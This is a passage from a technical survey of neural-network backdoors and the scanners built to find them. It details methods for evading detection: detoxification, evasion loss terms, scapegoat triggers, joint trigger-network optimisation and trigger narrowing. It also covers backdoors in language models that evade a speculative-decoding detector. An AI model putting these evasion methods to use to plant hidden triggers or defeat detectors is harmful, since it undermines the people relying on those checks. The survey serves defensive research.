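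Ordinary poisoning with sunset images planted a working backdoor, but the network had learned something simpler than the sunset style. A filter that tinted images purple also set it off, and ABS could reconstruct an equivalent filter. Cheng and colleagues remove such shortcuts with what they call controlled detoxification, which repeats three steps:

1. They run clean images and their sunset versions through the network and compare the activations. A neuron counts as compromised if the sunset style raises its activation by a lot, relative both to its normal value and to the highest activation in its layer.
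2. They train a small network, the feature injector, to alter clean images so that they excite the compromised neurons.
3. They add the altered images to the training set with their true labels and retrain the classifier, so that this shortcut no longer leads to the target label.

The feature injector minimises

−w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ − w₃·f₃ + w₄·f₄

where f₁ is the activation of the compromised neuron, f₂ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, f₃ is the visual similarity between the altered image and the original, f₄ is the classification loss for the target label, and the w's are weights. This is close to the second stage of ABS, which also tries to excite one neuron and leave its neighbours alone. The attacker in effect scans their own network and trains away whatever the scan finds. The rounds stop when the injector can no longer find a simple feature or the computing budget runs out.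 In the paper's example, the first two rounds mostly removed colour filters, and the features found in the third were subtler. The number of compromised neurons also fell, especially in the early layers.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine classifiers for small photographs, traffic signs, faces and ImageNet. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors, with anomaly indices between 1.31 and 1.92. ABS detected five of the nine before detoxification, all on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs, and none afterwards. Even before detoxification, it missed the two face recognisers and the ImageNet network, so the style trigger alone hid the backdoors in those three from ABS.

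Universal Litmus Patterns, trained on 1,000 networks from TrojAI's first round, missed all three DFST networks that Cheng and colleagues could test it on. None of its training networks had a DFST backdoor, and Cheng and colleagues judged that making enough of them would take too long. The detoxification step took between 1 and 2.5 hours per network on a single graphics card, so a defender who needs hundreds of examples would spend far more time than an attacker who needs only one.

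### Triggers in pieces and triggers made of ordinary things

A distributed trigger is split into parts. Xie and colleagues proposed this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Several malicious participants each train on one part of the pattern, and the attacker later stamps the complete pattern on an input. Splitting the trigger mainly helps the attacker evade checks on individual updates. The assembled trigger may still be a small, fixed pattern. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask values wherever they are, so four separate bars count no more than one square of the same area, and splitting should not hide the trigger by itself. It could make the trigger harder for TABOR to find, because TABOR penalises scattered triggers.

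A composite trigger combines features that the network has to recognise anyway. Wang and colleagues list the composite attack by Lin and colleagues among those that break the assumption of a static input pattern. A hypothetical photo classifier might recognise dogs and bicycles correctly but label any picture that contains both as "airplane". A patch that forces "airplane" would have to make the network detect both a dog and a bicycle, and it might be no smaller than the patches that force other labels without a backdoor. ABS would also have trouble, because the network needs its dog and bicycle neurons for ordinary pictures and none of them forces the label alone. Attackers can trigger a language model with a combination of ordinary words in the same way.

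Harikumar and colleagues use a whole picture of an everyday object as the trigger, instead of altering a host image. A traffic sign classifier might treat any photograph of a cat as a stop sign. They trained on at most 50 such pictures per network, and new pictures of the same kind of object had an average success rate of 81.5% on traffic sign networks and 90.8% on CIFAR-10 networks. The search for a universal patch has no trigger to find, because the attack doesn't stamp anything on other images.

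Harikumar and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ten networks for each dataset. It never singled out the attacker's target class, but it flagged six of the ten traffic sign networks and three of the ten CIFAR-10 networks because of some other class. A user who only wanted a verdict would have rejected those nine networks, which makes Neural Cleanse look better than it was. Harikumar and colleagues suspect that Neural Cleanse was behaving more or less at random on these networks. It is also debatable how far this attack counts as a backdoor, since a clean traffic sign classifier also has to assign a cat to some sign, although the attacker gains the knowledge of which one.

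### Invisible to people and invisible to scanners

Papers on these attacks often call a trigger "invisible" or "imperceptible", which can mean that people don't notice it or that scanners don't. Nguyen and Tran tested whether people notice triggers by mixing 25 traffic sign images with triggered copies and asking 40 people to judge which were genuine, after telling them how the attack worked. People misjudged 38.6% of the copies triggered by warping, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They misjudged at most 8.7% of the copies for each of the four older kinds of trigger tested, including patches and reflections.

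The warp is equally hard for people to see whether or not the attacker adds noise mode to the training, but Neural Cleanse catches only the network trained without it. "Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack" acknowledges that its trigger patterns look unnatural and gives making them less noticeable as a goal, yet Neural Cleanse passes the network. A person can see the sunset colours in a DFST image but has little reason to suspect them.

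*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that can hide triggers in up to three channels of an image, with each trigger activating a different backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the highest anomaly index was 0.81 for the single-target version and 1.65 for the multi-target version, and Neural Cleanse flagged neither. On Tiny-ImageNet, it flagged the multi-target version, although the trigger was meant to be just as imperceptible. The paper still calls the attack robust, because a scan that finds two of the targets leaves the attacker a third. That argument holds only if the user keeps the network after the scan flags it.

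The two kinds of invisibility protect the attacker at different times. A trigger that people can't see helps when someone inspects the training data or monitors the inputs while the model is in use. Someone scanning a downloaded network has no triggered images to look at, so only what the network learned matters.

### Searching inside the network

FeatureRE, a scanner that Wang and colleagues built in 2022, is based on the observation that even a trigger that looks different in every image has to lead to the same label, so the triggered images must become alike somewhere inside the network. They split the network at its last convolutional layer into part A, which turns an image into features, and part B, which turns features into a label. In networks trojaned with six different attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, most triggered images gave similar values on a small group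 of neurons, whatever else was in the picture. Geometrically, these images lie on a hyperplane in feature space.

FeatureRE searches for that group of neurons. Let a = A(x) be the features of a clean image x, m a mask over the neurons and t the values to put there. For a candidate target y, the search minimises

ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))

so that overwriting the masked neurons moves clean images to the target. This resembles the Neural Cleanse search, with features in place of pixels. However, features have no natural limits as pixel values do, and a search could find values that no real image would ever produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a small network F at the same time, which transforms images, and takes t to be the average features of the transformed images F(x). It also limits how much F may change an image, how much the masked features may vary between images, and how many neurons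 the mask may cover (5% by default). If the overwritten features reach the target more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

The table gives results for 20 trojaned and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each trigger. The first number in each cell is how many trojaned networks the scanner caught, and the number in brackets is how many clean ones it wrongly flagged.

| Trigger | FeatureRE | ABS | K-Arm | TABOR |
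|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 20 (1) | 18 (0) | 20 (0) | 20 (3) |
| Photo filter | 18 (1) | 13 (0) | 0 (0) | 5 (3) |
| Warping (WaNet) | 18 (1) | 11 (0) | 9 (0) | 3 (3) |
| Input-aware | 19 (1) | 3 (0) | 2 (0) | 3 (3) |

With WaNet networks for MNIST and traffic signs included, FeatureRE's average accuracy was 93%, compared with about 77% for ABS. The paper's wider tests cover four datasets and seven attacks. FeatureRE caught nine of ten networks with an all-to-all backdoor, and four of five with invisible triggers made for each image on a 200-class ImageNet subset. It needed only ten clean images per class. The paper cites DFST as an example of what older methods miss, but does not list it among the attacks tested. FeatureRE limits how much F may change an image, which could matter for a style trigger that alters every pixel.

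Wang and colleagues also reversed the sign of the activations that FeatureRE had identified. The average attack success rate fell from 96.8% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that the search finds the backdoor and not an unrelated weakness. But when they trained a backdoor to entangle the trigger's features with ordinary ones, detection accuracy fell to 65%. This attack also reduced the network's clean accuracy to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary patch backdoor.

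*DISTIL*, a paper on a newer scanner, describes another way to search for triggers without assuming a patch. This method, UNICORN, assumes that a trigger which isn't a patch in pixels may become one after a suitable transformation of the image, so it searches for an invertible transformation along with the mask and pattern. *DISTIL* lists two weaknesses of UNICORN: the amount of computation it needs and its reliance on the trigger's activations being separable from ordinary ones.

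BTI-DBF first identifies the features that the network needs to classify clean images correctly, then trains a generator to alter images so that those features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, and can retrain the network on the generated images to remove the backdoor.

### Looking for side effects

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, present TRODO, which does not reconstruct a trigger. They argue that learning a backdoor distorts a network's decision boundaries and leaves "blind spots", regions where the network confidently recognises images that belong to none of its classes. TRODO takes images from outside the task and records p(x), the highest probability that the network gives to any class. It then makes a small change to each image,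 using gradients, to raise that probability as far as possible. The network's score is the average of

p(x*) − p(x)

where x* is the changed image. For a ten-class network, p(x) should start near 0.1, and the same amount of change should raise it further in a trojaned network than in a clean one. The defender uses a clean network of their own to decide how large the change may be and what score counts as suspicious.

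The outside images work best if they resemble the real task. If some clean images are available, TRODO distorts them so heavily that they no longer belong to any class. Otherwise, it distorts images from Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 96.8% when the outside images came from another set of everyday photographs, but 78.7% when they came from a set of greyscale clothing pictures.

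Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets and eight attacks, including WaNet, the input-aware attack and colour changes. For all-to-one backdoors, TRODO averaged 90.7% accuracy with a few clean images and 79.4% with none, compared with 55.0% for Neural Cleanse, 58.1% for MNTD, 63.1% for ABS and 76.3% for FreeEagle. For all-to-all backdoors, TRODO reached 87.5% and Neural Cleanse 23.1%. Half of the networks were clean, so a scanner that called every network clean would score 50%. Neural Cleanse must therefore have flagged many clean networks as well as missing trojaned ones, and the comparison may exaggerate TRODO's lead.

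TRODO's lead over older methods mostly disappears on networks from the TrojAI competition. K-Arm was more accurate in the first round, at 90.0% to TRODO's 85.7%, and slightly more accurate in the third. TRODO was much faster, taking 107 seconds per network in the second round while K-Arm took 1,743. In round 11, where networks had up to 130 classes and some triggers worked only in a certain place, colour or texture, TRODO's accuracy was 61.3%. Mirzaei and colleagues also trained networks to hide the signal that TRODO measures, and the more successful of two attempts reduced its accuracy on all-to-all backdoors from 87.5% to 75.9%.

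DISTIL, the scanner that gives its paper its name, returns to reconstructing triggers but draws them with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. For each pair of source class s and target class t, it steers every step along the gradient of

log( f(t | x) / f(s | x) )

where f is the inspected network's probability for a class given the picture x. The picture thereby moves towards what the network sees as the target and away from the source. Once the network gives the finished pattern a probability of at least 90% for the target, DISTIL adds it to images of the source class. The pattern's strength is the average probability of the target minus that of the source, and the network fails the scan if the strongest pattern exceeds a fixed limit. In clean networks, the patterns should look like noise and transfer poorly to real images. The method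 can run without any clean data.

On BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, *DISTIL* reports accuracies between 87.6% and 92.8% for four network designs. For all-to-all backdoors, accuracy ranges from 81.3% to 90.8% across attacks, with 82% for WaNet and 89.6% for the input-aware attack. These last two results are surprising because DISTIL adds the same pattern to every image of a class, while neither attack uses a fixed trigger. A network may therefore respond to a shared pattern that the attacker never used. A search for the smallest patch would miss that pattern if it covers much of the image.

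DISTIL's AUROC on the TrojAI rounds ranged from 78% to 85% and was 80% in round 11. Searching every pair of classes took an average of 14.4 hours per network in that round, and a faster version took about 12 minutes.

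## Training a backdoor against a known scanner

The code of several scanners is public, so an attacker can run a scanner on their own network during training and change the network until the scan finds nothing. DFST's detoxification step already works this way. Detector-aware training is more direct. It adds the signal that the scanner measures to the loss that the network minimises:

ℓ = α₀·ℓ_main + α₁·ℓ_backdoor + α₂·ℓ_evasion

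Here ℓ_main is the error on ordinary images, ℓ_backdoor is the error on triggered images with the target label counted as correct, and ℓ_evasion is large when the scanner would flag the network as suspicious. The weights α₀, α₁ and α₂ set how much each goal matters.

### The first evasion penalty

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, proposed a penalty of this kind and built two versions of it to evade defences that compare a network's hidden activations on clean and triggered images.

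One version targets the clean-up step of Neural Cleanse. After the scanner recovers a trigger, the defender can prune (delete) the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. Tan and Shokri ran this pruning on their own trojaned network to find which neurons it would delete. They then retrained the network to shrink those neurons' activations to a tiny fraction of their old values while keeping the rest of the layer the same. This also shrinks the difference between clean and triggered images in those neurons, so pruning first deletes neurons that don't carry the backdoor. On a traffic sign network, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 8%. On the retrained network, accuracy fell sharply and the attack success rate rose, because the backdoor's signal grew stronger relative to the remaining activations.

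Tan and Shokri warn that this penalty "might not transfer well to other defenses". Their more general version adds a discriminator, a small second network that looks at the hidden activations and guesses whether the image carried the trigger. The main network minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) − λ·ℓ_D

where y is the label the attacker wants for the image x, and ℓ_D is the discriminator's error. The discriminator trains to reduce its error while the main network trains to increase it, until clean and triggered images look alike in that layer.

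They tested this version on two defences that search a training set for poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, filtering the data and retraining cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5% with one defence and 1.9% with the other. The disguised backdoor still succeeded 97.3% and 96.2% of the time. The general version did less well against pruning, which could still remove the backdoor, but doing so cut the network's accuracy to 20%.

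None of these tests used a scanner to decide whether a network had a backdoor. In the pruning test, Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender had already recovered the trigger perfectly, so the defender would know about the backdoor. The two data filters, like SCAn, need the training set.

### Blind Backdoors: training the network to resist the scanner's patch

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, designed the penalty to counter the Neural Cleanse search. Their attacker has less control than usual, because they only change the code that computes the loss in a shared machine learning library and never see the training data or the finished network.

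Such an attacker can't find good weights for the three losses by trial and error, so the code calculates them during training. It takes the gradient of each loss separately, g₀, g₁ and g₂, and chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

‖α₀·g₀ + α₁·g₁ + α₂·g₂‖²

A loss with a large gradient usually gets a small weight, which keeps it from dominating the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this weighting on a network that reads two-digit numbers, with one backdoor that adds the digits and another that multiplies them. Accuracy on ordinary images was 96.0%, compared with 94.5% with equal fixed weights. An attacker who trains the whole network could instead try several weights and keep the best.

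To evade Neural Cleanse, the code repeats two steps during training:

1. It holds the network fixed and runs the Neural Cleanse search for the target label, which returns a mask and pattern.
2. It holds the mask and pattern fixed and trains the network to give the correct label to images that carry them.

The evasion loss is ℓ(y, f(x′)), where x′ is an image stamped with the patch from the first step and y is its true label. Whenever the search finds a patch that works, training on this loss makes that patch ineffective, so the next search has to find a different one.

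Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored an ImageNet classifier so that a nine-pixel trigger makes it label any image "hen". They ran the scanner Neural Cleanse on a clean network, an ordinary backdoored network and a backdoored network trained to evade the scanner. Neural Cleanse found a small trigger mask in the ordinary backdoored network, but the mask it found in the evading network was larger than the clean network's. The evading network's accuracy was only slightly lower than the original network's (68.2% compared with 69.1%), and the trigger still worked on 99.94% of images.

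Since the nine-pixel trigger still works, a nine-pixel mask that forces "hen" must still exist, but training has made the search miss it. This is probably because the backdoor loss and the evasion loss conflict on patches that resemble the trigger, and the network satisfies both by responding to the exact pattern and ignoring approximations to it. Gradient descent has to pass through those approximations to reach the trigger.

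The evidence is thin, however, because the comparison covers one network of each kind and gives mask sizes, with no anomaly index or detection rate over many networks. The attacker also copies the scanner's search, including the weighting in the public Neural Cleanse code, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test the attack against a defender who uses a different weighting.

In "Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models", Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also claim that a blind attack can evade any known defence, but they trained a separate network against each of the three defences they tested. Only one of these, Neural Cleanse, is a model-level scanner. They treat it as representative of ABS and TABOR, which they did not run. They also argue that meta-classifiers would fail because the malicious code would plant backdoors even in shadow models that a defender trains on clean data. That is true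 only if the defender trains the shadow models with the same compromised library.

### SGBA: leaving the scanner a harmless patch

The scapegoat attack, SGBA, misleads the scanner's search by adding poisoned images to the training data, without an extra loss term. Its designers, He and colleagues, wanted a trigger that still works on images from every class, unlike TaCT's.

The attacker first trains a clean network and uses trigger inversion to recover a patch for each label. Because the network is clean, the patches have normal sizes. The attacker stamps them on some of the training images and labels each image with its patch's class. The patch for the target label is the scapegoat. Since Neural Cleanse starts with a large mask and shrinks it, He and colleagues expect it to reach the scapegoat before the much smaller real trigger. The attacker includes patches for the other labels so that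 the comparison between labels looks normal.

The real trigger has two separate pieces. Only images with both pieces get the target label, and images with one piece get some other label. The attacker places the pieces so that the scapegoat's area can't cover both. As the search shrinks its mask within that area, the mask can cover at most one piece, and one piece alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

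SGBA's second measure is meant to evade meta-classifiers. He et al. compared 2,304 clean and 2,304 trojaned MNIST networks and found that the weights of the trojaned ones usually vary more, especially in the later layers. SGBA therefore clips extreme weights in each layer during training to keep their variance close to that of clean networks, which could also make weight analysis harder.

The table gives average scores for ten networks of each kind, and a higher score is more suspicious. The ABS score is the share of images whose classification changes to the target when the best trigger ABS recovered is added.

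| Dataset | Neural Cleanse index: clean / BadNets / SGBA | ABS score: clean / BadNets / SGBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 / 10.47 / 1.03 | 31% / 96% / 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.39 / 6.73 / 1.56 | 18% / 74% / 38% |
| Traffic signs | 1.92 / 4.52 / 2.19 | 60% / 92% / 44% |

Neural Cleanse and ABS each detected none of the SGBA networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one in ten on traffic signs. TABOR found no backdoor in ten traffic sign networks. It searched only ten of the 43 labels in each, but these always included the real target. MNTD had an advantage because its shadow models included SGBA networks, but it detected only 9% of SGBA networks on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. These rates matched its false positive rates, so it did no better than guessing.

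The usual Neural Cleanse threshold of 2 flagged 63% of He and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks and 43% of their clean traffic sign networks, so they set a higher threshold for each dataset, between 2.9 and 4.2. With the usual threshold, the average SGBA network for traffic signs would fail the scan, but so would nearly half of the clean ones. The SGBA and clean networks have similar scores, so no threshold separates them well.

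SGBA also reduced accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10. SGBA networks classified 75.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 82.0% for clean networks, and the attack success rate was 85.7%, compared with 97.6% for BadNets. He and colleagues accepted this loss to evade MNTD. There was almost no loss on MNIST, and SGBA did better than BadNets on traffic signs. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the average ABS score was 5.8% for SGBA networks, 3.2% for clean networks and 25% for BadNets. The threshold was 88%, so ABS would probably have missed most ordinary backdoors there too.

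### Evil Twins: changing the trigger and the network together

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fix the trigger in advance and adapt only the network. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, adapt both. Their attack searches for a pattern r, a mask m and network weights θ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·ℓ_f(m) + ν·ℓ_s(θ)

where x′ is an image carrying the trigger and t is the target label. The term ℓ_f measures how much the trigger changes the image, and ℓ_s measures how much the altered network's behaviour changes on other inputs. The attack alternates between improving the trigger for the current network and retraining the network for the current trigger.

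Pang and colleagues found that a small change to the input can replace a large change to the network. In one experiment on traffic signs, they allowed the image to change by 5% of the amount needed to fool an unmodified network. This removed more than 48% of the side effects of changing the network alone, which leaves a scanner less to detect.

Pang and colleagues started from TrojanNN, an attack that builds a trigger to excite chosen neurons, and added the cost function of the scanner ABS to the losses for the trigger and the network. On CIFAR-10, ABS detected the basic attack nearly 100% of the time, but its detection rate for the optimised attack fell to 40% as the trigger's width grew to 0.4 of the image's width. They suggest that a larger trigger gives the attacker more room to optimise. They had to write their own version of ABS, and they measure the detection rate by the effectiveness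 of the best trigger it recovers, so the 40% may describe the strength of those triggers and not the share of networks caught.

A trigger of that size is about 13 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image and covers about a sixth of it. This evasion is therefore better suited to an attacker who can alter image files than to one who wants to use a small sticker.

Pang and colleagues also optimised a single attack against two defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. STRIP checks inputs while the network is in use. It blends each input with clean images and flags it if the network's prediction stays confident, because a trigger tends to dominate the blend. The attack penalises large masks and confident predictions on such blends. On traffic signs, with a trigger width of 0.4, it lowered the Neural Cleanse score by more than 2 compared with the basic attack. It also lowered STRIP's F1 score, which combines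 missed triggers and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, by more than 0.3. It is not obvious why penalising large masks helps against Neural Cleanse, which flags small ones. The benefit may come mostly from optimising the trigger and the network together.

*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, adapted the same attack separately to ABS, STRIP and adversarial retraining, which retrains a suspect network on inputs designed to fool it. The adapted attack outperformed the original against all three, and larger triggers again helped.

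### When the defender changes settings or scanners

An attacker must choose which scanner to train against before releasing the network, while the defender can use any scanner that exists later. How much this helps the defender depends on whether the evasion carries over to other settings and scanners.

He and colleagues tested a defender who suspects a scapegoat and restricts where Neural Cleanse can search. The defender either slides a small window over the image and searches only inside it, so that the scapegoat doesn't fit, or blocks out a rectangle over the scapegoat and searches everywhere else. The average index stayed between 1.13 and 1.59 on all three datasets, even when the unblocked area contained both pieces of the real trigger. He and colleagues explain that the natural patches of other labels also tend to lie near the centre of the image, so blocking that area disturbs the search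 for every label.

The SGBA paper presents the split trigger as essential to this result. In its example, a one-piece trigger had an index of 0.39 in a full search and 1.39 in a small window that contained it, while the split trigger reached only 0.68 in a window. This difference supports the argument, but 1.39 is still below the usual threshold. Both restrictions also keep the search in pixel space. The tests did not include a scanner like FeatureRE, which searches the network's inner features, so it is unclear whether SGBA would evade one.

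An attack that evades some defences can fail against one that uses a different signal. TaCT defeats Neural Cleanse and ABS, but SPECTRE, a filter that looks for poisoned images in the training set, catches most of its poisoned images. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports that SPECTRE removed at least 90% of them, but less than 7% of those from attacks designed to evade this kind of defence. Like the other data filters, SPECTRE needs the training set.

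Another method, SmoothInv, searches for a trigger using a single image and a smoothed version of the network, which averages the network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) tests it on networks backdoored with the Blind Backdoors method, including some trained with an extra loss that makes the backdoor ineffective in the smoothed version. SmoothInv still recovered working triggers, but the tests don't measure how often it would flag a clean network as backdoored.

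A defender can also combine scanners, but this can increase false alarms. If two scanners each wrongly flag 5% of clean networks, their errors are independent, and the defender rejects any network that either one flags, then about 9.8% of clean networks are rejected. Pang and colleagues tried using Neural Cleanse to recover a candidate trigger, which STRIP then used to test inputs. This improved on STRIP alone by less than 0.2 in F1 score against their optimised attack, and did worse than STRIP alone against the basic attack.

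The attacker can respond by adding a loss term for every scanner, though the terms may conflict. A more general approach is to train the network to resemble clean networks as a whole, without targeting a particular scanner's signal.

### When evasion weakens the backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaded Neural Cleanse while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, because the backdoor does not depend on the size of the mask that the scanner's search finds. Other detectors measure something more closely tied to the backdoor itself, and evading them reduces accuracy more.

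DECREE scans encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that other people use to build classifiers. It searches for a small patch that makes the encoder's outputs for different images similar. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) describes an attacker who knows this and minimises

ℓ_attack − α·ℓ_sim

where ℓ_sim falls as the outputs for triggered images become more alike. The attack loss pulls every triggered image towards the same target, while the other term pushes triggered images apart. The resulting encoder passed the scan, but the attack success rate in a classifier built on it fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. A trigger that works 70% of the time may still be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

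Training a backdoor to evade a detector that checks inputs during use can also weaken the attack. One such detector, TRACE, looks for triggers in the inputs of object detection models, which locate objects in images. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) finds that during ordinary backdoor training, an evasion loss rises as the backdoor loss falls. Adding the evasion loss to the training objective partly evaded TRACE but significantly weakened the attack.

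*SpecGuard* (2026) extends this to speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models in which a small draft model proposes text and the large model accepts or rejects it. A triggered backdoor makes the large model reject more of the draft's proposals. An attacker can train the backdoor with a penalty on this drop in acceptance. With a light penalty, the backdoor stayed fully effective, but the detector's AUROC was still 0.920. Penalties strong enough to hide the drop also greatly reduced attack success.

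Each of these three papers proposes a detector and an attack meant to defeat it. Researchers attacking their own detector have less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a better loss or trigger, so a determined attacker may have to give up less to evade detection than the papers report.

An attacker can also try to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so that approximate triggers can't guide a scanner's search. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attacker trains the model to label images correctly when they contain a slightly altered trigger. The scanner, which searches for a trigger using images from outside the task, still detected these backdoors reliably.

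## Triggers too precise for gradient search to find

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker had to know which scanner to expect. An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find for any gradient-based scanner by making the trigger more specific, so that an input must match it more exactly for the backdoor to fire. When near-copies also work, a search only has to get close, and partial successes guide it there, but a search for a trigger that requires an exact copy gets no such guidance because a slightly wrong guess does no better than a completely wrong one.

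### A one-dimensional picture

Suppose a trigger is a single number between 0 and 100, such as the brightness of one pixel, and the true trigger is 60. The scanner minimises a loss that is 0 when a candidate trigger makes the network assign every image to the target label and 1 when it does this for none. In an ordinary backdoored network, the loss might be 1 everywhere except within 20 of the true value, where it falls in a straight line to 0 at 60. A search from a random number has a 40% chance of starting on this slope. If it starts elsewhere, the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. With ten random starts, the chance that at least one lands on the slope is 99.4%.

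If the attacker narrows the slope so that it begins only 1 away from the trigger, the trigger works as well as before, but a single start has a 2% chance of landing on the slope. The chance that at least one of ten starts lands there is 18%, and the scanner would need about 228 starts to raise it to 99%.

Even a search that lands on the narrow slope may miss the trigger. The size of each gradient descent step is the steepness of the slope times a rate that the defender chooses, and the narrow slope is 20 times steeper than the wide one. At a rate of 20, the search moves one unit per step down the wide slope, but on the narrow slope it jumps from 59.5 to 79.5, past the trigger and back onto flat ground. A rate of 0.05 is low enough for the narrow slope, but the search would then need 8,000 steps to get down the wide one.

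Real triggers have many pixels. With just two, the chance that a single start is close enough on both is 16% in the wide case and 0.04% in the narrow one. The loss around a real trigger isn't flat either, because natural features like antlers also create slopes, and a search that misses the trigger often ends at one of these features.

### Why near-copies usually work

In ordinary poisoning, no training images contain a near match to the trigger, so the network can learn a loose rule for recognizing the trigger.

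In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measure how loose this rule is using the trigger effective radius, which is the smallest change to the trigger's own pixels that stops the network from giving a triggered image the target label, averaged over many images. Backdoors often tolerated more noise than ordinary classification did, which they attribute to the simple features of most triggers, such as geometric shapes. They compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each. Neural Cleanse did better against attacks with a larger radius, and the radius explained about 60% of the variation in its AUROC. This is modest evidence that the radius is the cause, because there were only ten attacks and they also differed in other ways.

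*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) supports the claim that near-copies are common. Its experiments used a standard adversarial attack on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, searching for a small image change that forces a chosen label. The search found alternative triggers without guidance from the network's internal features. The paper acknowledges that some of these may be shortcuts unrelated to the backdoor. When the search could settle on any wrong label, it did not favor the backdoor's target, so for most images the backdoor is not the nearest weakness.

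### Gradient Shaping

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the radius directly by planting the same backdoors with and without their method, GRASP. It adds a small number of training images that carry the trigger with random noise on its pixels and keep their true labels. This resembles WaNet's noise mode, but it works with any trigger, and the attacker only has to add images to the training set.

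The network now has to give different answers for the exact trigger and a noisy copy of it, so its output must change over the short distance between them. Without the near-misses, it could change gradually over the much longer distance between a clean image and a triggered one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the near-misses make the output change faster as long as the noise is smaller than that longer distance. (The paper's abstract describes the method as reducing the change rate, and Reese and colleagues repeat this in their summary, but the proof and the experiments are about raising it.)

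They also prove, for two kinds of simplified function, that a gradient search is more likely to succeed when the region around the trigger is wide. The first kind is one-dimensional and made of straight segments. The second has many dimensions and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out false minima. Real networks have many false minima, so the evidence for GRASP comes mainly from its experiments.

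These covered seven attacks and four scanners that use trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse, TABOR, K-Arm and Pixel, which represents the trigger's colours with smooth functions that make the search easier. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks, first without near-misses and then with them. The Adaptive-Blend attack makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network.

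| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-Arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 79.9% → 54.7% | 84.0% → 56.1% | 85.3% → 60.1% | 91.8% → 80.2% |
| Composite | 67.9% → 53.5% | 65.9% → 58.6% | 70.1% → 61.0% | 85.2% → 72.9% |
| Evil Twins | 68.0% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 55.3% | 76.9% → 71.9% | 79.8% → 71.1% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 67.1% → 54.2% | 66.5% → 56.3% | 68.2% → 57.2% | 76.9% → 62.8% |

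Neural Cleanse and TABOR drop to little better than guessing. Pixel gets worse too, but it still detects narrowed BadNets as well as Neural Cleanse detected the ordinary version. The Pixel results don't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that GRASP defeats all known gradient-based inversion methods. The paper also describes training only two networks of each design per dataset, too few to give such fine-grained AUROCs, so it is unclear how many networks each AUROC was computed from.

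The recovered triggers were also less useful for repairing the network. They overlapped with the real trigger by less than 20%, and they worked almost as well on clean networks as on the backdoored ones, so the search had probably found natural features. Retraining a BadNets network to ignore the patch that TABOR recovered cut the attack success rate by 97.5 percentage points, but the same repair cut it by only 1.5 points when the backdoor used GRASP.

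Searching in smaller steps, as the one-dimensional picture suggests, did not help Neural Cleanse. Zhu and colleagues tried three optimisers with learning rates down to a tenth of the lowest usual one, and its AUROC stayed at around 55%.

### What narrowing costs the attacker

Zhu and colleagues tested whether narrowing a trigger makes it more likely to fail when the whole image is digitally distorted. Under the strongest change in brightness, the narrowed trigger worked on 69.2% of images and the ordinary one on 74.6%. Under a medium change in contrast, the narrowed trigger worked on 33.2% and the ordinary one on 16.8%. The near-misses contain random noise on each pixel, so the network may have learned to reject only that kind of change.

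The attacker can narrow the trigger only so far. If the backdoor tolerates less noise than the network's ordinary classification, the defender can disable the trigger by adding a little noise to every input, without changing normal predictions. But ordinary BadNets backdoors tolerate far more noise than the main task does, so the attacker can narrow the trigger considerably before reaching that point.

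Zhu and colleagues also tested whether narrowing makes the network easier to detect with methods that don't invert triggers. They ran five such detectors, which they group as weight analysis, although only Trojan Signatures reads the parameters alone. On CIFAR-10, narrowing lowered the AUROC of ABS from 67.4% to 63.1%, of MNTD from 69.2% to 66.0%, and of Trojan Signatures from 68.9% to 60.5%. On MNIST, the AUROC of Trojan Signatures rose slightly, from 67.3% to 68.0%. Zhu and colleagues tested each detector on an attack they had chosen because it already evaded such methods, so detection was already weak before narrowing. These results therefore don't show whether narrowing a plain BadNets backdoor would make it easier for weight analysis to find.

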